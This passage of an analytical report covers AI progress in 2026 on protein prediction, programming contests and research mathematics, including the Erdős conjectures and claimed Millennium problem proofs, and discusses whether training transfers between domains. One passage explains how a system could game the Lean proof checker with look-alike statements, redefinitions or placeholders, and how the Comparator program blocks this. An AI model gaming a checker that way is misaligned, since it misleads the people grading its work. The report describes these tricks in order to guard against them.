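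The 2026 contest, CASP17, concentrated on these weak areas. The organisers told laboratories that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well, so a low average score would not mean that the programs had become worse. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for immune complexes such as antibodies. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The announcement came from the supercomputer centre itself and gave rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the winning predictions of immune complexes were good.

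### Effects on biology and drug development

Biologists have adopted the predictions widely. The public AlphaFold database covers the proteins of 48 organisms and most of Swiss-Prot, a large reference collection of protein sequences. The Scientist reports that a collaboration including Google DeepMind has added almost two million predicted complexes. Experimenters also use predictions to interpret their own X-ray and microscope data, which speeds up some of the slow work that produced the archive. But the number of stored predictions is a poor measure of scientific progress, because each one takes so little effort to produce. To estimate AlphaFold's effect on research, one would need to know what the same laboratories would have discovered without it.

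The strongest recent claims in drug development come from companies. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Isomorphic Labs, which shares a parent company with Google DeepMind, announced a Drug Design Engine in February 2026. The company says the engine improves substantially on AlphaFold 3 at tasks including antibody binding and binding strength, but the system is proprietary, so this is hard to check. Aureka (2026) says it won AIntibody, a blinded antibody design contest, with a design that beat the best experimental result. The contest's results appeared in a scientific journal, but this description of them is Aureka's own.

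Other groups are trying to fill the gaps in the data. According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, a group of drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open-source relative of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 structures from their private collections, and it outperformed models trained on public data. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules within five years. People's willingness to pay for so many new experiments suggests that they see data as a main bottleneck.

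Better predictions can help chemists choose which molecules to make, but that isn't evidence that medicines reach patients sooner, since a candidate still has to pass slow clinical trials. A molecule can also bind to its target exactly as predicted and still be harmful or useless.

### General models and proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general language models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. The latest models matched or beat specialised programs on most of the company's computer tests. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small proteins (about 11%) based on shapes from GPT-6.2 bound to their intended targets. Specialised AI had chosen the amino acids for those shapes and helped to select the candidates, so GPT-6.2 was only partly responsible for the result.

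The same models are very weak at AlphaFold's task. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives their average TM-scores, which measure how similar two structures are on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and an unreleased OpenAI model 0.38, while ESMFold2, a specialised program, scored 0.93. General models similarly trail Stockfish at chess.

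Few human experts would be good at designing proteins but bad at predicting their structures. Models may show this combination partly because a designer can choose simple, regular shapes, whereas a predictor has to deal with whatever evolution produced. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports a similar unevenness in other models. In tests by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo, Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised systems at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's tests included unpublished structures, and some successful designs differed greatly from the originals, which counts against simple copying. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the skill came from general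 reasoning.

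## Competitive programming: general models beat the best contestants

General language models are still far behind specialised programs at chess and predicting protein structures, but they have overtaken the best humans in programming contests. In July 2026 an OpenAI system built around a general model won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, a contest between some of the world's best competitive programmers.

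### What a contest supplies

A contest problem comes with a complete specification of what input the program will receive, what output it must produce, and how much time and memory it may use. The organisers run each submitted program on hidden tests and award points automatically.

The main difficulty is usually finding a fast enough method. Suppose the task is to check whether any two of 200,000 numbers are equal. Testing every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons. A program that sorts the numbers first needs only about 3.5 million, because equal numbers end up next to each other. Real contest problems require ideas that are much harder to find.

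Contests differ in how much feedback they give. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the two olympiads in the table below. The rules for the other two contests come from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) and *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

| Contest | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
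| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School students compete alone on six problems in two five-hour sessions | Up to 100 points a problem, with partial credit for easier versions; 50 submissions a problem |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals | University teams of three share one computer for five hours; 12 problems in 2025 | A program must pass every test; each wrong attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes |
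| AtCoder algorithm final | Finalists compete alone on five problems | Points for each solved problem; each wrong attempt adds 5 minutes |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Finalists compete alone on one problem over two days | Points for the quality of the answer; the final ranking uses new test inputs |

Training a model on such problems also requires the tests. Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites. They kept a problem only if correct solutions passed its tests and wrong ones failed. For training by trial and error, they found about 4,000 problems with reliable tests, and 3,219 of these ran quickly enough. As with the Protein Data Bank, the feedback was easy to get because other people had already done the work, in this case by writing the problems, tests and solutions.

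### Learning from test results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a checker can score. Ficek and colleagues applied it to the smaller of their two models as follows:

1. The model receives 64 problems and writes 16 programs for each, reasoning at length before every answer.
2. A computer compiles each program and runs it on the tests.
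3. A program that earns full credit gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.
4. The training software compares each program's reward with the rewards of the other 15 attempts at the same problem.
5. It adjusts the model so that the text of the better attempts becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. The updated model then tries new problems.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a value called its advantage:

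advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the other 15 attempts

If 4 of the 16 programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and each failed program has an advantage of 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time.

A single reward of 0 or 1 for a whole answer, which can run to about 255,000 tokens, gives much less information per attempt than AlphaZero's search, which supplies a target for every move. The reward doesn't show which step of the reasoning was wrong. The method also needs a supply of problems at the right difficulty because, unlike a self-play opponent, a fixed set of contest problems doesn't get harder as the model improves.

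In NVIDIA's experiments, the smaller model gained less from reinforcement learning than from imitation. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it to reproduce 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. The table gives average scores out of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems. A gold medal required 438.3. In the first three rows, the model could submit only one program per problem.

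| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 | 273 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not attempted |
| With five rounds of submission and revision | 468 | 502 |

The small gain from reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the method in general. The researchers used the version from the 39th update, which had scored best on a separate set of problems, and lacked the resources to try the method on the larger model. The model they trained had also learned from verifiable rewards beforehand, so its starting score already included some of the benefit.

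### More computing at answer time

The last row of the table shows the effect of giving a trained model more computation while it works on a problem. Making many attempts helps even when each one will probably fail. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real attempts share mistakes, so the actual chance is lower. Even with independent attempts, submitting ten of the 200 programs at random gives only about an 18% chance of including a correct one. A good system therefore has to choose well among its attempts and learn from the ones that fail.

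NVIDIA's GenCorrect procedure does this in up to five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. Software discards those that don't compile, groups the rest by similarity and submits one program from each of ten groups. The contest returns a score for each easier version of the problem. In the next round the model sees some of its earlier programs with their scores and tries to fix their shortcomings. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50.

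The larger model's average score on the 2025 IOI rose from 344 in the first round to 502 in the fifth, while its average on the 2025 ICPC rose only from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less information than IOI's partial scores. That is plausible, but the model also had less room to improve at ICPC, where it solved three-quarters of the problems in the first round.

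### The record up to 2025

DeepMind's AlphaCode, presented in 2022, wrote large numbers of programs for each problem and grouped those that behaved alike before choosing which to submit. It ranked in the top 54% of competitors on the contest website Codeforces, about the level of an average participant.

OpenAI attempted the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a system with extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for selecting answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later, an OpenAI system scored at gold-medal level and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, behind five students.

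In the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, an OpenAI model worked for ten hours without human help and came second. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model led for most of the contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

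An AI system first beat every human entrant at a major final in September 2025, when OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at ICPC. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it needed nine submissions for the hardest (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5, which OpenAI also offered to the public, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the other one and chose which programs to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access.

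Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems at the same contest, enough for second place among the university teams. One was Problem C, which none of those teams solved. In this problem, liquid flows through a network of ducts into several reservoirs, and the program must set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Each duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

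Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain how Gemini solved it. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, because a standard technique finds the best duct settings once the priorities are fixed. It then used the minimax theorem, a result that Go and poker researchers also rely on, to swap the order of the two choices. With priorities that add up to 1, the idea is roughly:

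best possible value of the smallest flow = lowest value, over all priorities, of the best priority-weighted total flow

The right-hand side is easier to compute. As the priorities vary, its value forms a bowl with a single lowest region, so the program can compare two points and discard the part of the range beyond the one with the higher value. People would call this step insight if a student had taken it. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

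ICPC contestants are students who compete in teams of three and share one computer, so these results don't show that AI was better than the world's best programmers. There is no newer ICPC result to compare, because ICPC now lists its 2026 World Finals for April 2027.

### AtCoder, July 2026

AtCoder's 2026 finals, which OpenAI sponsored, were a harder test. The organisers offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who finished first and beat OpenAI's system, but nobody in either division won the prize.

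The heuristic division came first. Heuristic contests set optimisation problems, similar to planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, where nobody can compute the best possible answer and contestants try to find a better one than their rivals. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, but that OpenAI's system, in Psyho's words, "completely demolished" them. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

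The algorithm division lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists the same length for the public version, up from five hours the year before. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. No human finalist solved problem E, so the point values imply that tour1st solved A, B and D.

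| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved by tour1st |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved by tour1st |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved by tour1st |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. This time it made several failed attempts at both problems in the first two hours. Psyho concluded that AI had got past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was helpless. The system solved E between the third hour and the seventh, though The Decoder doesn't give the time.

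Different problems were evidently hard for OpenAI's system and for the human finalists. None of the finalists solved C, which the system solved easily, while at least one solved D, which took the system three hours. The total scores are also a poor measure of the gap, because the system reached the maximum and the contest could not show how much harder a problem it could have solved.

According to Minaiev, the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness that used more computing power when answering. The system had no internet access. He said that six months earlier, OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems.

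Understanding AI says this was probably the last time that people had a realistic chance against the best AI models in a programming contest. The speed of improvement supports that prediction for contests of this length. It is weaker evidence for contests that last weeks, because the finalists lost under a time limit, and Psyho's estimate suggests that they could have matched the heuristic result with more time.

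This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that machines win where speed matters. But speed here means doing several days of a top programmer's thinking in two days or less. Many more jobs involve that kind of thinking than involve the rapid, exact calculation they had in mind for chess.

### NVIDIA at the 2026 informatics olympiad

A month later NVIDIA ran its larger model on the IOI problems during the contest, before the problems were public. The system scored 535.4 out of 600. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400. A gold medal required 361.12. As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had previously outscored the top human on a set of IOI problems.

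The system followed the contest's rules on time, submissions and internet access, but it was not an official entrant and the olympiad did not supervise the run. Its lead was also fairly small compared with how much its score varied by chance. When the researchers later repeated the contest five times with their standard procedure, the scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have finished behind Xu. The system was probably better than the best student that year, but it was not certain to win.

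NVIDIA built this system specifically for the contest. The researchers used the 2025 problems to choose its settings and trained it on solutions by GLM-5.2, which had scored better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also compressed the model, which let it write 3.7 times as much text in the same time. Compression lowered its score on the 2025 contest from 59.4% to 52.8% when it wrote one program per problem, but the researchers judged that many slightly worse attempts were more useful than fewer, better ones.

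In the last round, the model wrote up to 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200. It also wrote test inputs and a scoring script. Software used these to choose the ten most promising programs. Over the whole contest, the model could write up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 in total.

NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, so the two five-hour sessions required at most 7,600 processor-hours. The paper doesn't give the cost, and it acknowledges that the system and the human contestants didn't have equal resources. The published accounts of OpenAI's contests don't even include a processor count. It is therefore unclear whether the winning systems were cheaper than hiring a champion for a day, which matters for their practical use but not for whether they solved the problems.

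### How general the winners were

By contrast, OpenAI's Rohaninejad said that the company did not train any model specifically for ICPC. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that one "family of general reasoning models" produced the 2025 results at AtCoder, IOI and ICPC, as well as a gold medal in mathematics (post reproduced in OKX's *Trending topics*, 2025).

A general model may still have practised for contests. Google says it used reinforcement learning to train Gemini on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. OpenAI's statement rules out training for one particular event, but its model could still have trained heavily on similar problems. The victories therefore don't establish that skill learned elsewhere transferred to contests, since nobody outside the companies can tell how much of it came from contest practice.

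Specialisation may also matter less than NVIDIA's method suggests. With one program per problem on the 2025 IOI, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%, although it was not built for the contest. NVIDIA's model learned from GLM-5.2 and moved closer to its performance, scoring 59.4% before compression. Ficek and colleagues say their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

Lin and Cheng make the broader claim that contests require the same skills as fields such as drug and microchip design. They are right that those fields also need people to plan a solution and carry it out without errors. But in a contest, somebody else has already specified the problem exactly and written the tests, while a drug designer usually has neither an exact specification nor tests.

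Chess and Go had already supported conclusion (a), that human skill is not the ceiling in the domain. Programming supports it in another domain, though contestants had hours or days rather than unlimited time. Programming also strengthens the case for (b), that the training method works elsewhere. AlphaZero's method needed a game with an opponent, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can use any written task that has an automatic checker. So far, this extends the method only to more tasks where feedback is easy to get.

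The largest difference concerns (c), that the same system is capable in other domains. AlphaZero's Go network could only play Go. GPT-5 solved as many ICPC problems as the best university team, and people also used it to write letters and explain tax rules. The AtCoder winner ran on a model comparable to GPT-5.6. Google DeepMind's argument from superhuman results had lacked a case like this, in which one model is both broad and better than the best humans at a difficult task.

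A general model can be capable in other domains without being superhuman in them. GPT-5.6 Sol plays chess only at the level of a strong amateur, and it scored poorly on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions.

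## Mathematics, and whether training on it helps elsewhere

Checking a mathematical proof can take years, while testing a contest program takes seconds. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the argument passed a complete computer check only in November 2026.

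By then AI companies had announced solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. What these results show about general capability depends on how anyone knows the proofs are right, and on whether training on mathematics makes a model better at anything else.

### Two ways to score a proof

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, one such language, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by basic logical rules.

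Lean's kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. An AI system could therefore get undeserved credit by proving an easier statement that looks like the right one, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or leaving a placeholder where a hard step should be. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* how a program called Comparator blocks these tricks. It compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A person still has to check that the trusted copy matches what mathematicians meant.

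Experts can instead grade proofs written in ordinary prose, which works for any kind of mathematics but takes much more labour. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, needed 30 referees to grade 39 submissions in its second round, with two or three reading each submission. On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one of the four AI systems passed. The referees could also judge originality and clarity, but the organisers would have to repeat the grading process for every new system. A language model can grade prose with less labour, but it may accept an argument that only looks convincing, and a system trained on its verdicts could learn to write such arguments.

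### AlphaProof and the olympiads

DeepMind's AlphaProof took the formal route. Its training loop resembles AlphaZero's, with Lean in place of the rules of a game:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary prose into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of each statement or of its opposite, while a neural network suggests the next steps.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training makes the steps of successful proofs more probable.

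*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports that AlphaProof trained on millions of automatically translated problems. Mistakes in translation did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise on it and Lean could check the answer.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored enough for a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving four of the six problems. A year later, language models did better while writing in ordinary prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, without tools and within the students' time limits.

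OpenAI claimed that score itself, based on grading by former medallists. The olympiad's graders also gave Google DeepMind's answers 35 points that year. But official grading shows only that the answers were right. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisers couldn't validate the methods, including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped.

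In the same article, a mathematics professor objects that such models often write several solutions and submit the best one, which is like letting a group of students confer. Many students also won gold, so the result wasn't superhuman. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

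FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of much harder problems from Epoch AI, came closer to research. The problems have definite answers, so a computer can mark them. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The corrections make an exact comparison hard, but they can't account for most of the rise. However, a correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound, and somebody already knew the answer to each problem.

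### Problems that nobody had solved

Companies' early claims about solving open math problems were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

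Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model had found a family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs, by a margin that grows as points are added. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. Bloom, who had corrected the 2025 claim, counts this result among those that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in research mathematics.

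In August OpenAI published ten more results that Astra had found. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People helped turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated them into Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

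### A test with a fixed list of problems

Announcements like these can't show how often a model succeeds, because companies rarely list the problems it failed to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao has also pointed out that outsiders often don't know what the attempts cost, how much people helped the model, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and without internet access or human guidance.

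GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's success rate implies a cost of about $10,000 per solution:

expected cost per solution = $300 / (2/68) ≈ $10,200

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It settled five conjectures in total.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
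|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Colouring infinite networks that almost need only two colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Finding every tree of a given size in a dense network | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Possible growth rates in a network problem | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

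The conjecture in the first row is one Erdős worked on in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers gives a different sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* such numbers. Doubling each time gives 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the multiplier can't fall below some fixed positive number. Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes if *n* is large enough.

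Astra solved two of the conjectures every time it tried, so those successes were not lucky guesses. But it made 172 further attempts at 56 of the others and solved none. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Spending more evidently helps, but with this method it helped with only three more problems.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean. Lean's library also lacks many standard results, so the model may have to prove those too. The figure of 2 in 68 quickly went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, by people or by AI, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

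### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because a family can cover several questions and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

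OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Some revisions concerned proofs, and others concerned hypotheses or citations.

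Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released about a third of the results with a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42% of the main results in late November. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the difference. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

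Experts had not read all of the manuscripts, so three withdrawals among 722 do not show that the error rate is very low. Many are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland responds that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not how much help the model had in finding it.

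### The famous problems

Three of the largest claims of autumn 2026 concern Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

| Problem | Who announced it | Formal check | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), one case | OpenAI, September | Yes | 166 pages, which experts find very hard to read |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (particle physics), part of the problem | OpenAI, October | None published | OpenAI has withheld its 1,147 pages |
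| Riemann hypothesis (the spread of prime numbers) | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November | Yes, including independent checks | None yet |

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof, but that James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, so the certainty of the formal proof doesn't extend to the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

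Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The dispute is about credit, but it also affects what the result shows about AI, because completing a promising human approach is less impressive than finding it.

Alpöge says he chose the general approach to the Riemann proof by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released only Lean code because a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the 17 million lines of code have passed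 independent verification, though the Clay institute has not recognised the proof.

Unlike the contests with Kasparov and Shin, these cases had no human opponent working under the same conditions. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so if the proof stands, a person working with AI did what no one had managed without it. The Erdős results are clearer evidence of what AI can do on its own, because nobody guided the model during the attempts.

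### How AI has made checking cheaper

Formal checking used to take a lot of expert work because someone had to translate each proof into Lean. In May 2026, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks with AI was still full of errors. In September, a large group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof was spread over tens of thousands of pages and no one person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

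This matters for the objection that AI wins only where feedback is easy to get. Research mathematics had a clear standard of correctness, but feedback was slow and laborious because experts had to read each proof. AI has made feedback much easier to get by becoming better at translating proofs into a form that a proof checker can verify. A task that lacks easy feedback can therefore gain it later, though this happened in mathematics because mathematicians had already agreed on what a correct proof is. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that nobody has found a way to translate a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into something a proof checker could settle.

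Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, reads the Riemann result similarly. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He adds that this includes improving AI itself, so he finds the prospect alarming even though it excludes what can't be tested.

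### Choosing questions and judging importance

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that settling all 68 Erdős conjectures would show only that a system can answer questions, not that it can pose them. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

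People also still judge which problems are important. Bloom calls his choice of conjectures very personal and subjective. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the problems in another of its collections by significance (*About FrontierMath*). Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known techniques. A list of solved problems can therefore grow quickly without mathematics advancing much.

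People may not be the only ones who can choose good questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in its manuscripts, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a question is easier than knowing whether it is worth the effort, and no checker scores a question's worth. The usual test is whether other mathematicians find the answer useful, which can take decades to learn.

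### Does training on mathematics transfer?

OpenAI says a general-purpose reasoning model found the unit distance result, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. Its researcher Jerry Tworek said the 2025 olympiad model had received very little olympiad-specific preparation, and that the same reinforcement learning system had produced the company's general agent for ChatGPT. As with the programming contests, these statements don't establish transfer, because OpenAI may have trained the models on all these kinds of task.

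To measure transfer, researchers can take two copies of a model, train one on mathematics alone, and test both on something else:

transfer = score of the trained copy − score of the untrained copy, on a task outside mathematics

Suppose training on mathematics raises a model's score in programming from 40% to 46% but lowers its score at following instructions from 80% to 70%. Transfer is then +6 points to programming and −10 points to following instructions. Such losses do occur, because training on one subject can overwrite what a model learned about others.

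*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared gains in mathematics with gains on other tasks in more than 20 openly available models that did well on mathematics tests. The other tasks included scientific questions, programming, planning and logic, as well as conversation and following instructions, which need less reasoning. The gains carried over to other areas in only some of the models.

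The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison couldn't show why. Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve on other tasks too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model favor the better answers it already writes, which changes the model less than training it to copy someone else's answers.

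The experiment is direct evidence that training on mathematics can help elsewhere. It also shows that a high mathematics score alone isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, since two models can reach similar scores through methods that have opposite effects on other skills. Most of the training gains in NVIDIA's contest-programming model came from imitation, so its results are weak evidence of how its training affected other skills.

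But the experiment used a fairly small model, and the tests outside mathematics were still benchmarks. Learning to check a calculation and try another approach would probably help with science questions and programming puzzles. It might help much less with a medical decision, where the difficulty may be missing information. Reddy M and Karmakar argue that recent progress has been concentrated in mathematics, programming and other areas with a reliable checker, which would mean that transfer to other areas has been limited. They rely mainly on earlier papers and did not compare progress across domains themselves.

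### Why scores that rise together prove little

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI has analysed this pattern as a common factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores between models. A similar pattern in people is one of the main reasons for speaking of general intelligence, but the pattern in AI systems does not by itself show that they have a general ability that training on mathematics improves.

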